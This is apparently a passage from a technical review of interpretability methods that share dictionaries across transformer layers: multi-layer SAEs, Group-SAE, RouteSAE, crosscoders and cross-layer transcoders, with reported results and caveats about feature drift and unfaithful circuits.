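| Shared-direction | Each column of $B$ is a positive multiple of the same column of $A$ | Can be low if some features grow much more than others | Centred cosine, then held-out reconstruction |
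| Shared directions after one rotation per layer | $B = cQA$ for a rotation $Q$ and a number $c$ | 1 | Procrustes on held-out tokens |
| Crosscoder | The same feature strengths at both layers, sparse enough to recover; no relation between $A$ and $B$ | Can be anything from near 0 to 1 | Held-out reconstruction of both layers from one set of latent activations |

Only the middle design matches what CKA measures. For white feature strengths, a score of exactly 1 means the two Gram matrices are proportional, which happens only if $B$ is a rotated and rescaled copy of $A$. A crosscoder needs much less than this, and a shared-direction dictionary needs more, because the rotation must also leave the feature directions unchanged.

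Token-wise cosine is the easiest measure to add to CKA. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) computes both, after centring. A low cosine with a high CKA suggests a rotation between layers, in which case a dictionary with fixed directions may not fit both. Usama and Jung group layers by cosine by default, and use CKA only for the four models where cosine doesn't produce usable groups. A high cosine is weaker evidence than a low one, because strong features dominate it. A feature that makes up 1% of a vector's squared length could turn by 90 degrees and lower that token's cosine by only 0.01.

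Procrustes alignment can distinguish a rotation between layers from other changes. The researcher fits the best rotation on one set of tokens, then measures the error on a second set with and without it. If the errors are similar, a dictionary can use the same directions in every layer with little loss. If the rotation removes most of the error, a dictionary could keep one set of directions and rotate them for each layer. The second set is essential because a rotation in 4,096 dimensions has about 8.4 million adjustable numbers and can fit a small sample by accident.

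Reconstruction error on held-out text tests the dictionary directly. For a shared-direction dictionary, the researcher trains an SAE at one layer, freezes it, and measures its FVU at the other layer. This is compared with the FVU of an SAE trained at that second layer, with the same size and number of active latents. A crosscoder needs a stricter test, in which the latent activations are computed from the first layer alone and the decoder predicts the second layer's activations from them. Otherwise, the total error could be low even if some latents served only one layer and the rest only the other.

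An average FVU can hide the failure of a rare feature, so it helps to compute the error separately on tokens where that feature is active. Even perfect reconstruction doesn't show that labels still apply, as the rotated four-point example showed, so the researcher also has to check that each latent fires on the same tokens at both layers. *Unraveling Syntax* (2025) notes that CKA doesn't identify which features two models share, and cosine and Procrustes don't either without a dictionary.

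Testing whether a latent keeps its effect across layers requires intervening on the model as well as measuring similarity. *The System Prompt Illusion* (2026) combines CKA, Procrustes and cosine with causal patching, which means copying activations from one run of a model into another and observing how the output changes. For a shared dictionary, the equivalent intervention would be to remove the same latent at each layer in turn.

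## How well does one dictionary with fixed directions work across layers?

A single dictionary with fixed directions can reconstruct nearly all the layers of a small language model about as well as separate dictionaries can. On a given token, most of its latents are active at only one layer or a short run of layers, which is less than we would expect given that the residual stream is a running sum. Some latents also respond to different inputs at different layers, even though their directions are fixed. There are fewer results on larger models, and they are weaker.

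### The first dictionary for every layer of a transformer

In *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning*, Yun, Chen and colleagues (2021) fitted one dictionary to all twelve layers of BERT. They reasoned that each layer adds to the output of the layers below it, so one set of directions should describe every layer's vectors. Three years later, Lawson and colleagues took the same approach with a sparse autoencoder.

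Their method had no encoder. For each activation vector $x$, an optimiser searched for the non-negative strengths $\alpha$ that minimised

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\|x - \Phi\alpha\|^2 + \lambda \sum_j \alpha_j$$

where the columns of $\Phi$ are the dictionary's directions. A second step then adjusted the directions to fit the strengths, and the two steps alternated. Rare words got extra weight in the second step so that "the" and "a" would not dominate.

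Yun and colleagues averaged each latent's 1,000 largest activations at each layer to see where in the network that latent matters. The curves were fairly smooth. Latents for the meaning of a single word peaked in early layers and then slowly weakened, while latents for phrases and sentence patterns grew stronger with depth.

A latent's meaning can drift across layers even when its direction is fixed and its curve is smooth. One latent, for example, responds to the word "left". In the word embeddings (layer 0), it responds equally to all senses, including the left hand and the left wing of a party. By layer 4, its strongest activations are all on "left" as a verb, as in "he left the building". A classifier that used only this activation at layer 4 identified the verb with an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 96.5%, about the same as a version of BERT trained to label parts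 of speech.

Yun and colleagues also named the pattern behind each of ten latents and checked how many of its 200 strongest activations fitted that pattern at different layers. Six of the ten show the range:

| Pattern | Layer 4 | Layer 6 | Layer 8 | Layer 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| African names | 99% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Something unfortunate happening | 94% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Places in the form "city, state" | 51.5% | 91.5% | 91% | 77.5% |
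| Lists of nouns | 8% | 98.5% | 100% | 100% |
| Institutions with their abbreviations | 0% | 15.5% | 39% | 63% |
| Unit conversions in parentheses | 0% | 0% | 64.5% | 95.5% |

A label based on the last latent's activations at layer 10 would be wrong for all 200 of its strongest activations at layer 4, where it responds to parentheses and numbers in general, such as football scores and journal page numbers. The label for African names works at all four layers. The researchers picked these latents as typical examples, so the table doesn't show how common each kind is.

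### Training one sparse autoencoder on every layer

Lawson and colleagues call their shared TopK autoencoder a multi-layer SAE. Each layer's vector for a token is a separate training example, so running a billion tokens through a 12-layer model produces 12 billion examples. The examples are not labeled by layer.

The first approach joined a token's vectors from all the layers into one long vector. It was dropped because it produces a single set of latent activations per token, which can't show at which layer a latent switches on or off.

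The main SAEs have 64 times as many latents as the residual stream has dimensions, with 32 active at a time. The last column below expresses the rise in loss as the geometric mean probability that the model gives to the correct next token, relative to its original value.

| Model | FVU | Rise in loss | Probability kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.097 | 0.565 | 57% |
| Pythia-160M | 0.106 | 0.432 | 65% |
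| Pythia-410M | 0.081 | 0.414 | 66% |
| Pythia-1B | 0.095 | 0.404 | 67% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.106 | 0.487 | 61% |
| GPT-2 small | 0.093 | 0.759 | 47% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.210 | 1.483 | 23% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.299 | 0.347 | 71% |

For the three smallest Pythia models, Lawson and colleagues also trained a separate SAE on each layer with the same settings. Each single-layer SAE performed best on its own layer, and the multi-layer SAE performed comparably to it there. This comparison excludes the last layer, whose vectors mainly encode the next-token prediction and have a different structure. The result is the best evidence that layers can share directions without losing much reconstruction quality, at least in models with up to 410 million parameters.

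The results for Gemma and Llama are harder to explain. Model size alone probably isn't the cause, since FVU hardly changes between Pythia-70M and Pythia-1.4B, which has 20 times as many parameters. Which result is worse also depends on the measure. Llama has the highest FVU in the table but the smallest rise in loss, while the probability Gemma gives the correct token falls by more than three quarters. Gemma's SAE improved slowly, so the researchers trained it on about 2.5 billion tokens instead of 1 billion, but it still did worse than the others on loss.

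Without single-layer SAEs for these two models, we can't tell how much of the error comes from sharing one dictionary across layers. In *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026), even SAEs trained on single layers of Llama-3.1-8B reconstructed only 26% to 55% of the vector at a text's last token, compared with 90% to 96% for Gemma. Sharing is therefore less likely to explain Llama's high FVU than Gemma's, although the study used different SAEs and looked at only one token position.

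Gemma 2 2B is also the model in which Usama and Jung found a CKA of at least 0.8 for every pair of layers. If CKA predicted how well a shared dictionary works, Gemma should have been among the easiest cases.

### Active at many layers, but seldom for the same token

Because the residual stream carries information forward, Lawson and colleagues expected a latent that became active at one layer to stay active at later layers. Over 10 million tokens, most latents were active at several layers. But for a single sentence, far more of the latents were active at only one layer.

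Two ratios measure this contrast. Suppose a latent in a 12-layer model is active at layer 2 for half of its tokens and at layer 8 for the other half, always with the same strength. Its active layers have a mean of 5 and a variance of 9. If the combined activity of all latents is spread evenly over the 12 layers, the variance in layer number for that combined activity is 11.9.

- The first ratio divides the latent's variance by the variance for all latents, which here gives $9/11.9 \approx 76\%$. It is high if a latent is active at widely separated layers over many tokens.
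- The second ratio divides the variance for one token by the latent's overall variance. Each token activates this latent at one layer only, so the ratio is 0. If every token activated it at both layers, the ratio would be 100%.

In the trained SAEs, the first ratio was between 54% and 88% and tended to rise with model size. The second was roughly 1% to 10%. The typical latent is therefore active over a wide range of layers, but over a much narrower range for any one token.

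A latent's activity on a single token can be "much narrower" and still span several layers. In a 24-layer model with evenly spread activity, the total variance is about 48. A latent with 80% of that has a variance of 38. If the second ratio is 10%, the variance for a single token is 3.8, close to the variance of 4 for a run of seven neighbouring layers. If it is 1%, the variance is 0.38, which is between the values for runs of two and three layers. The ratios alone are compatible with latents that are active at several layers, so the claim that most are active at a single layer depends on the plots for individual sentences.

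Lawson and colleagues also point out a weakness in the first ratio. A latent active only at layers 0 and 5 has a higher variance than one active at layers 2, 3 and 4, even though it is active at fewer layers. When they enlarged the dictionary, the first ratio rose, but the number of layers at which a latent was regularly active fell. Larger dictionaries may therefore have more specialised latents.

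### Is drift the obstacle?

Lawson and colleagues conclude that representation drift is a significant obstacle to finding meaningful variables with SAEs, and that the growing size of the changes layers make may be another. This fits well with the observation that in larger models, the vectors at neighbouring layers point in more similar directions and latents are active at more layers. But newly added features also change the direction of the vectors, so this observation doesn't show that the old features changed direction.

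To test whether each layer mostly uses its own basis, the researchers converted each layer's vectors with a tuned lens, a learned correction that maps an intermediate layer's vectors to the form used at the last layer. They applied the correction before the encoder and reversed it after the decoder. If the layers' bases did mostly differ, latents should have stayed active across more layers with the correction.

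The effect was modest. The spread for a single token increased, as the drift explanation predicts. The spread over many tokens decreased, with the first ratio staying between 37% and 41% across dictionary sizes. Lawson and colleagues describe the overall results as qualitatively similar. The increase in the model's loss shrank from 0.565 to 0.274 for Pythia-70M but doubled from 0.414 to 0.827 for Pythia-410M.

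Correcting features with a tuned lens is a weak test of drift, because the lens is trained to predict the model's output rather than to align features across layers. It maps a feature vector $v$ at layer $\ell$ to $v + W_\ell v$, where the matrix $W_\ell$ differs from layer to layer. The correction may therefore create some drift as well as remove some, since a feature with the same direction throughout the residual stream could have a different direction at every layer once corrected.

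Another test is whether the SAE learned near-duplicate latents. If a feature's direction turned a little at each layer, the SAE might learn several copies of the same latent, each with a slightly different direction and active at a different depth. Lawson and colleagues found few pairs of latents with high cosines. In Pythia-70M, the cosine between a latent and its closest neighbour averaged 0.275, compared with roughly 0.18 for the same number of random directions. This makes a gradual turn with one latent per step unlikely. It doesn't rule out larger turns, because two directions 73 degrees apart, the average that Henry found for concepts, have a cosine of only 0.29.

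The TopK rule could also make latents switch off even when no feature's direction has changed. Suppose the latent for French has the 20th-largest activation at layer 5. If the next few layers add 15 stronger features, the latent drops to 35th place, and an SAE that keeps only the 32 largest activations sets it to zero, even though the French vector is still in the stream at full length. The stream's growth with depth makes this worse, because the SAE standardises its inputs and so scales the French vector down more at later layers.

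Lawson and colleagues found that latents tended to be active at more layers when the SAE could keep more of them, as we would expect if latents compete for places. That result combines many tokens, so it isn't direct evidence about individual tokens. A better check would use the encoder's dot products before TopK. If a latent's dot product stays high after the latent switches off, stronger latents have displaced it, but if the dot product falls to near zero, the feature has moved to another direction or the model has erased it. Until someone separates these cases, the fact that latents are active at only a few layers is poor evidence for how much directions drift.

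### Group-SAE uses angles between layers to decide what to share

A compromise is to share a dictionary only among layers that are already similar. Ghilardi, Belotti and colleagues (2024), in *Group-SAE*, use a similarity measure to make that choice. Their measure is the angular distance between a token's vectors at two layers,

$$d(x, y) = \frac{1}{\pi}\arccos\left(\frac{x\cdot y}{\|x\|\,\|y\|}\right)$$

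averaged over 10 million tokens. It is 0 for vectors that point the same way, 0.5 for perpendicular ones and 1 for opposite ones. This is a rescaled form of token-wise cosine, so unlike CKA it detects rotations. The reasoning behind it is that a latent's activation depends on the angle between its direction and the input, which means that two vectors at a small angle should activate similar latents.

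The method then has three steps:

1. Start with each layer in its own group. Merge the two groups whose most distant layers are closest together, and repeat until $G$ groups remain.
2. For each $G$, find the largest distance inside each group and average these over the groups. Ghilardi and colleagues call the result the average maximum angular distance (AMAD).
3. Choose the smallest $G$ with an AMAD below 0.2, and train one SAE per group.

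The threshold comes from experiments in which reconstruction worsened faster once AMAD passed about 0.2, which corresponds to an angle of 36 degrees and a cosine of 0.81.

Ghilardi and colleagues tested the method on three Pythia models. They compared it with two alternatives that need the same amount of computation: groups of nearly equal size, and a separate, smaller SAE for each layer.

| | Pythia-160M | Pythia-410M | Pythia-1B |
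|---|---|---|---|
| Layers in the model | 12 | 24 | 16 |
| Groups chosen | 6 | 9 | 6 |
| Computation saved | 42.5% | 53.3% | 53.7% |
| FVU, groups chosen by angle | 0.108 | 0.138 | 0.182 |
| FVU, evenly spaced groups | 0.114 | 0.145 | 0.189 |
| FVU, smaller SAE for each layer | 0.115 | 0.146 | 0.188 |
| Rise in loss, groups chosen by angle | 6.0% | 5.9% | 6.4% |
| Rise in loss, evenly spaced groups | 5.4% | 6.0% | 6.6% |
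| Rise in loss, smaller SAE for each layer | 7.4% | 7.1% | 8.1% |

Compared with full-size SAEs for every layer, grouping increased FVU by about 0.015 and made the rise in loss about 0.6 percentage points larger. The savings are slightly overstated because the totals appear to leave out the last layer, which needs its own SAE. Including it would lower the savings by several percentage points.

Choosing groups of layers by angle helps little. It lowers FVU by only 0.006 or 0.007 compared with dividing the layers evenly, and in Pythia-160M the even division disturbs the model's predictions less. Most of the benefit comes from sharing a dictionary between neighbouring layers, which doesn't require measuring similarity.

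The groups are also small, with at most four layers each. Pythia-160M has five pairs and one layer on its own, which lowers the average because its distance from itself is 0. The published averages imply that the eighth and ninth layers, which share an SAE, are about 0.25 (45 degrees) apart. A model can therefore pass the threshold even if some of its groups don't.

A small angle also doesn't guarantee that two layers use the same latents. Suppose a vector is the sum of 128 equally strong, mutually orthogonal latents, which is the number that these SAEs keep. If the next layer replaced 24 of them, almost a fifth, with 24 others, the cosine would be $104/128 \approx 0.81$ and the distance would be just under 0.2.

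When Ghilardi and colleagues put all the layers except the last into one group, they got the worst reconstruction and the largest effect on predictions. The angular distance between the farthest layers was 0.45 to 0.48, so their vectors were almost perpendicular. The grouping result seems to contradict that of Lawson and colleagues, whose single SAE did about as well as separate ones on two of the same models.

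Differences in training probably explain much of the gap. Every SAE in the Group-SAE study was trained on a billion vectors, regardless of how many layers it covered, so the single-group SAE for Pythia-160M got only about 90 million from each layer. Lawson and colleagues used a billion vectors per layer, and their dictionary was four times as large relative to the width of the residual stream. One dictionary for all layers may therefore need as much capacity and training as several smaller ones, and if so, sharing saves little computation. The FVU values in the two studies aren't directly comparable because the SAEs keep different numbers of latents active.

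Ghilardi and colleagues also tested whether the shared latents were interpretable. One language model wrote an explanation for each of 64 latents per SAE, and another used it to predict which texts would activate the latent. The explanations scored about as well for the chosen groups of layers as for separate SAEs. A stricter test of sharing would be to write the explanation from one layer's examples and score it on another layer's. An explanation of Yun and colleagues' unit-conversion latent based on layer 10 examples would fail at layer 4.

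### RouteSAE picks one layer for each token

Shi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Route Sparse Autoencoder to Interpret Large Language Models*, also train one SAE on several layers, but give it only one layer's vector per token. A small component called a router selects the layer. It sums the token's vectors from all the candidate layers, multiplies the sum by a learned matrix to get one score per layer, and converts the scores to probabilities. The SAE then reconstructs the vector from the most probable layer, multiplied by that probability.

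RouteSAE was tested on layers 3 to 11 of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which has 16 layers, and compared with a TopK SAE trained on layer 11 alone. With 64 active latents, RouteSAE found 22.5% more interpretable features, and its interpretability score was 22.3% higher. To count as interpretable, a latent had to exceed a fixed activation strength in at least four contexts. The score was GPT-4o's average rating of 100 such latents, on a scale from 1 to 5.

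Some of RouteSAE's gain over the single-layer SAE seems to come from training on several layers, which contain a wider variety of features than layer 11 does, rather than from the learned router. A version with random routing sometimes found even more features than RouteSAE, though the number dropped faster as more latents were active. Its interpretability scores were higher than the single-layer SAE's but lower than RouteSAE's.

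RouteSAE's normalised reconstruction error was slightly higher than the single-layer SAE's, at about 0.18 compared with 0.15. Shi and colleagues caution that the two errors were measured on different data, since vectors from several layers are more varied and harder to reconstruct. The model's output changed less when its vectors were replaced with RouteSAE's reconstructions than with the single-layer SAE's. But RouteSAE's replacements were made at whichever layer the router had chosen, while the single-layer SAE's were always made at layer 11.

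RouteSAE's design provides little evidence about whether features persist across layers, because the SAE never reconstructs the same token at two layers during training. The training objective also rewards the router for choosing vectors that are easy to reconstruct, which may not come from the layer where a feature is strongest. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that their method is not yet optimised for finding features that span layers. RouteSAE is better evidence that one list of directions can hold features from many layers than that any single feature keeps its meaning across them.

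### Larger models and other architectures

The largest language model in these studies has about 3 billion parameters, and the only results for models above 1.4 billion are the two weak ones for Gemma and Llama. As of early December 2026, no one appears to have published a replication of either the multi-layer SAE or Group-SAE on a much larger language model.

In the closest follow-up, *SharedSAE*, Lei and Yao (2026) trained one dictionary on four blocks of the image generator Stable Diffusion XL, across all 50 steps in which the model turns noise into a picture. The SAE reconstructs what each block adds, divided by the typical size of that block's additions. All blocks share the same decoder directions, but each has a small learned adapter that adjusts its vectors before they reach the encoder.

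The shared dictionary had an average FVU of 0.400, compared with 0.492 for four separate SAEs, and used 28.1 million parameters instead of 104.9 million. The comparison is uneven because the separate SAEs were built earlier, for a version of the model that generates a picture in one step. Removing the adapters gave a more informative result: the effective number of independent directions in the dictionary fell from 433 to 187, so many latents had become redundant. The fixed decoder directions worked best when the encoder could treat each block a little differently.

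*ReSAE* (2026) takes nearly the opposite approach for language models. It fits a linear map that predicts one layer's vectors from those of an earlier layer, subtracts the prediction, and trains a separate SAE on what remains. This avoids storing information carried over from earlier layers again in every dictionary, and the map can account for a feature whose direction changes between layers. But the layers no longer share a single list of latents, which is what made a shared dictionary attractive.

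### What reconstruction scores leave untested

FVU can stay nearly steady while the set of active latents changes. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) shows this across training rather than across layers, using one fixed SAE on a language model as it went through reinforcement learning. FVU rose only from 0.521 to 0.539, but the overlap between the latents active before and after training (those in both sets divided by those in either) fell from 1 to 0.716.

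*Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) analyses what happens to a fixed dictionary when a model learns from its own output. In its simplified mathematical model, adapting the dictionary can restore reconstruction quality, but this doesn't guarantee anything about how individual features are organised. The same limit applies to a dictionary adapted to many layers at once.

The largest gap in the evidence concerns the effects of individual latents. Shi and colleagues changed what the model wrote by increasing single latents. Raising one for the Olympics, for example, made Llama mention the Olympics whatever the question was. Lei and Yao suppressed latents linked to nudity, and only 1 of 139 problem images still triggered a detector. However, they selected the ten most relevant latents separately for each block, so the intervention could succeed even if different latents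 were responsible for nudity at different depths.

Removing the same latent at different layers would test whether it has the same effect at each, but only on tokens where it is active at all of those layers. Such tokens may be rare for many latents in multi-layer SAEs.

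## What happens when a feature may change direction from layer to layer?

A crosscoder gives each latent a single activation per token, shared across layers, but lets its direction differ from layer to layer. In the first published experiment, on an 18-layer language model, most latents changed direction across layers, and the crosscoder achieved a lower loss than separate SAEs with the same total number of latents. Later work has raised concerns that such latents may not draw on many layers and that dictionaries spanning layers may leave out steps of the model's computation.

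### One activation, many directions

Lindsey and colleagues proposed the crosscoder in October 2024. Its encoder multiplies each layer's vector $a^l$ by a matrix for that layer, adds up the results and applies a ReLU:

$$f = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_l W_{\text{enc}}^l\, a^l + b_{\text{enc}}\Big)$$

Here $f$ holds one activation for each latent. Every layer then has its own decoder, which turns the same activations into a reconstruction of that layer's vector:

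$$\hat a^l = W_{\text{dec}}^l\, f + b_{\text{dec}}^l$$

Suppose French text appears along the first coordinate at layer 4 and along the second at layer 5, so that a French token has the vectors $(2,0)$ and $(0,2)$. A latent can add half of the first coordinate at layer 4 to half of the second at layer 5, which gives an activation of $1+1=2$. With decoder directions $(1,0)$ for layer 4 and $(0,1)$ for layer 5, it reconstructs both vectors exactly.

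Meaning drift is harder for a crosscoder to represent. If layer 6 erases the French signal outside quotations, the reading stays at 2 from layer 5 to layer 6 inside a quotation but falls from 2 to 0 outside one, so the crosscoder needs two latents. One could stand for French in quotations, and the other, whose decoder would have length zero at layer 6, for French elsewhere.

### Why the penalty adds up the decoder lengths

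As in older SAEs, the training loss adds a sparsity penalty to the reconstruction error:

$$\sum_l \|a^l - \hat a^l\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i \sum_l \|W_{\text{dec},i}^l\|$$

The penalty multiplies each latent's activation by the sum of its decoder lengths over all layers. A natural alternative is to join the latent's decoders into one vector and use its length. For a latent with a decoder of length 1 at each of 18 layers, the sum is 18, while the length of the joined vector is $\sqrt{18} \approx 4.2$.

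Lindsey and colleagues preferred the sum partly because it makes the loss comparable with that of separate SAEs. Eighteen SAE latents with the same activation and decoders of length 1 would also have a penalty of 18. The sum is also better at revealing latents that belong to particular layers. Shortening a decoder by a small amount reduces the sum by the same amount, however short the decoder already is, so training can push weak decoders to zero. With the joint length, the reduction gets smaller as the decoder gets shorter, so very short decoders can remain at many layers. However, the joint length gives a better trade-off between error and sparsity if each active latent is counted only once for the whole model.

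Under the sum, a latent's penalty is not reduced for spanning layers. The pressure to share comes from the limited number of latents, because one that covers ten layers frees nine others to represent something else.

### The 18-layer experiment

Lindsey and colleagues trained one crosscoder on the residual stream at all 18 layers and compared it with 18 separate SAEs. They rescaled each layer's activations first, so that all layers contributed comparably to the loss. A crosscoder with $F$ latents takes as much training compute as 18 SAEs with $F$ latents each, or $18F$ in total, so the comparison depends on what is held equal:

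| Held equal | Result |
|---|---|
| Total number of latents | The crosscoder has a substantially lower loss |
| Loss | The crosscoder takes about twice the training compute at large budgets |
| Reconstruction error | The crosscoder has far fewer active latents across the whole model |

The first result shows that the layers share a lot of correlated structure. The last result is partly due to how features are counted, because a feature that persists through ten layers counts once in the crosscoder and ten times among the SAEs. This is the right way to count for someone who has to label the latents, but the result doesn't mean that the crosscoder describes any single layer better.

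In a random sample of 50 latents, the decoder length mostly peaked at one layer and decreased in the layers before and after it. The decrease was sometimes sudden but more often gradual, and many latents had substantial decoder lengths at most or all layers.

Most latents' directions were much more stable than chance, yet they drifted substantially, even between layers where the decoder vectors were long. Some latents kept a fairly steady direction across all the layers where their decoder vectors had appreciable length. Others persisted through the whole model but changed direction quickly. Lindsey and colleagues took this as a sign that the residual stream does not just carry these features along passively.

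A change in direction alone doesn't show whether layer 6, for example, keeps a feature's old vector $v$ and adds a perpendicular vector $w$, or replaces $v$ with $w$. Henry's concept directions had the same ambiguity. Crosscoder decoders have lengths as well as directions, however, which offers a way to resolve it. After undoing the rescaling of the layers, a researcher could compute

$$\frac{d_5 \cdot d_6}{\|d_5\|^2}$$

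where $d_5$ and $d_6$ are the latent's decoders at the two layers. The result is 1 if layer 6 adds $w$ and keeps $v$, and 0 if it replaces $v$ with $w$.

### What an MLP does to a feature's direction

A smaller experiment in the same note suggests one source of the drift. Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder on the residual stream just before an MLP and the output that the MLP adds to it. The encoder received only the stream as input, but the decoders were trained to reconstruct both.

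They then compared each latent's two decoder lengths and found three clear groups. Some latents existed only in the stream before the MLP, some only in its output, and some in both. Those only in the output are features that the MLP newly computes, and they often seemed more abstract than their inputs. One fired on words that express uniqueness, such as "special" and "exceptional", while its strongest inputs each fired on particular words of that kind.

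The latents present on both sides of the MLP matter most for drift. Among those with 30% to 70% of their decoder length on the output side, the input and output directions had a weak positive correlation on average, with a lot of variation. The MLP seems to pass on many features in a different direction without transforming them nonlinearly. Because the MLP's output is added to the residual stream, such a feature gains a second direction and usually keeps much of the first. This fits Oskin's finding in small models that most of what a layer adds is a fixed linear function of its input.

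### Do the latents really draw on many layers?

Lindsey and colleagues asked readers to treat the note like results presented at a lab meeting. They had the impression that the latents were about as interpretable as SAE latents, but had not tested this systematically. The most direct follow-up to the note reported less favourable results.

*fmxcoders* (2026) tested crosscoders on GPT-2 small, two Pythia models and Gemma 2 2B. On average, only one or two layers effectively drove each latent's activation, even though decoder lengths were spread evenly across layers. An even spread doesn't show that a latent reads from many layers, because decoder length measures only how much it writes to each one. Neighbouring layers resemble each other, so a latent that reads only layer 9 can help to reconstruct layers 5 to 13.

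Many of these narrowly driven latents responded to surface patterns such as digits. The crosscoders also did worse than per-layer SAEs on a probing test, which measures how well latents identify known properties of the text.

The proposed remedy builds the encoder and decoder matrices from a smaller set of shared factors and masks randomly chosen layers during training. Together, these changes raised the average probing score (F1) by 10 to 30 points, enough to overtake the per-layer SAEs, and cut squared reconstruction error by 25% to 50%. *fmxcoders* reports that the number of latents that a language model classified as representing semantic concepts rose roughly tenfold, to between 1,200 and 3,300 per model.

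These results suggest that the standard objective is a poor way to find features that span layers, even when they exist. They also weaken the 18-layer experiment as evidence about drift. If a latent gets its activation from one layer, its decoder at a distant layer is whatever direction best predicts that layer from the activation. That direction could belong to a different feature that tends to occur on the same tokens.

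### Restricting where a latent may read

The original crosscoder is acausal: a latent's activation can depend on layer 15 and still help to reconstruct layer 3. That is acceptable for describing activations but awkward for explaining a computation, since layer 15 cannot have influenced layer 3. Other designs restrict where each latent reads and writes:

| Design | Each latent reads | Each latent helps to reconstruct |
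|---|---|---|
| Acausal crosscoder | The stream at every layer | The stream at every layer |
| Weakly causal crosscoder | The stream at one layer | The stream at that layer and later ones |
| Cross-layer transcoder | The stream before one MLP | The outputs of that MLP and later ones |
| Per-layer transcoder | The stream before one MLP | The output of that MLP |

The causal designs come closest to the hypothetical case in which Lindsey and colleagues reduced 13 per-layer latents to three. When each feature has one latent, a researcher who finds that an early feature matters at a late layer can trace it directly to the layer that computed it, without following a chain of copies.

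The weakly causal crosscoder needed three to four times as many latents as the acausal one to reach the same loss. It used training compute slightly more efficiently than the acausal crosscoder, but slightly less efficiently than separate SAEs. The compute figures come from a simple implementation, and Lindsey and colleagues thought that code exploiting sparsity might make the weakly causal crosscoder more efficient than SAEs.

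They also tried restricting each latent to a window of neighbouring layers. The loss changed fairly steadily as the window grew from one layer to all 18, so no window size was clearly the best compromise between performance and compute. A windowed crosscoder did about as well as a smaller unrestricted one that used the same compute.

### Cross-layer transcoders

The causal design with the most influence has been the cross-layer transcoder. An ordinary transcoder is a sparse network that takes an MLP's input and predicts its output, so researchers can study its latents in place of the MLP's neurons. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, let each latent contribute to later MLP outputs as well. At layer $\ell$, the latent activations $z^\ell$ and the predicted MLP output $\hat y^\ell$ are

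$$z^\ell = \text{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^\ell\, x^\ell), \qquad \hat y^\ell = \sum_{k \le \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{k\to\ell}\, z^k$$

where $x^\ell$ is the residual stream and JumpReLU sets every value below a learned threshold to zero. The decoder $W_{\text{dec}}^{k\to\ell}$ carries latents from layer $k$ to the output of layer $\ell$, so a latent can write along a different direction at each layer.

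The researchers replaced every MLP in an 18-layer model with the reconstructions. They tested the result on tokens that the original model predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence. With 10 million latents, the replacement model gave the same top prediction as the original on about half of these tokens.

To explain a single prediction, they draw an attribution graph. Its nodes are the active latents, the input tokens, the possible outputs and the reconstruction errors, and its edges show how much each node contributes to another. Ameisen and colleagues compared graphs from cross-layer and per-layer transcoders with 10 million latents each:

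| | Cross-layer | Per-layer |
|---|---|---|
| Average path length from input to output | 2.3 | 3.7 |
| Completeness score | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Replacement score | 0.61 | 0.37 |

The completeness score is the share of the important nodes' inputs that comes from latents or tokens rather than errors. The replacement score is stricter and counts only influence that runs all the way from the input tokens to the output.

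Shorter paths can account for nearly all of the difference in replacement scores. If about 80% of the input to each node is explained, a path of 2.3 steps is fully explained about $0.80^{2.3} \approx 0.60$ of the time. The per-layer graphs have about 78% explained and paths of 3.7 steps, which gives roughly $0.78^{3.7} \approx 0.40$. Both results are close to the measured scores, so the advantage of cross-layer transcoders depends on whether their shorter paths are real.

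Some shortening is to be expected because the residual stream grows with depth, so a model has to keep amplifying a feature for later layers to detect it. A per-layer transcoder needs a new latent at each step, whereas a cross-layer transcoder can use one latent for all of them. For a prompt that pairs Zagreb with Croatia and then gives Copenhagen, the per-layer graph contained a path of length seven made only of Copenhagen latents. The cross-layer graph reduced them all to latents at layer 1.

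But Ameisen and colleagues noticed that the cross-layer graph also lacked an exchange between latents that appeared in the per-layer graph. There, Copenhagen latents activated a Denmark latent, and the two kinds then reinforced each other. If this exchange also happens in the model, they wrote, the cross-layer transcoder is unfaithful to the model's mechanism. They cautioned more generally that even perfect reconstruction on the training data wouldn't guarantee that the mechanism was the same.

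### A dictionary that skips a step

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a paper from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, turns this caution into a broader objection. The researchers built a network by hand to compute (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where each input is 1 or −1 and XOR is true when its two inputs differ. The computation takes two steps:

1. The first layer has four neurons: $\text{ReLU}(a-b-1)$, $\text{ReLU}(b-a-1)$ and the same pair for $c$ and $d$. One neuron of a pair outputs 1 if that pair of inputs differs.
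2. The second layer has one neuron, which adds up the four outputs, subtracts 1 and applies a ReLU. It outputs 1 only if both pairs differ.

They then trained a cross-layer transcoder on all 16 possible inputs. It reconstructed both layers perfectly, but none of its second-layer latents fired. Its first-layer latents worked as a lookup table, with one latent for each of the four inputs that make the statement true, and wrote the final answer directly into the second layer's output. A graph based on this transcoder would show the answer coming straight from the inputs, even though removing the second-layer neuron from the real network destroys the answer. A per-layer transcoder did learn the second step, because at the second layer it could read only that layer's input.

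The objection is that the sparsity penalty rewards such shortcuts. Ameisen and colleagues used the penalty

$$\lambda \sum_{\ell,i} \tanh\big(c\,\|W_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell}\|\, z_i^\ell\big)$$

where $c$ is a constant and $\|W_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell}\|$ is the joint length of all the latent's decoders. This is the version that Lindsey and colleagues had decided against for crosscoders. Giving a latent four decoders of equal length instead of one only doubles the joint length.

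The tanh function further reduces the penalty added by extra decoders, because it levels off at 1. If the quantity inside the brackets is 2 for a latent with one decoder, the penalty is $\tanh 2 \approx 0.964$ times $\lambda$. With four decoders, the quantity is 4 and the penalty is $\tanh 4 \approx 0.999$ times $\lambda$, an increase of less than 4%. Using a new latent at each of the three later layers would instead add $0.964\lambda$ per layer.

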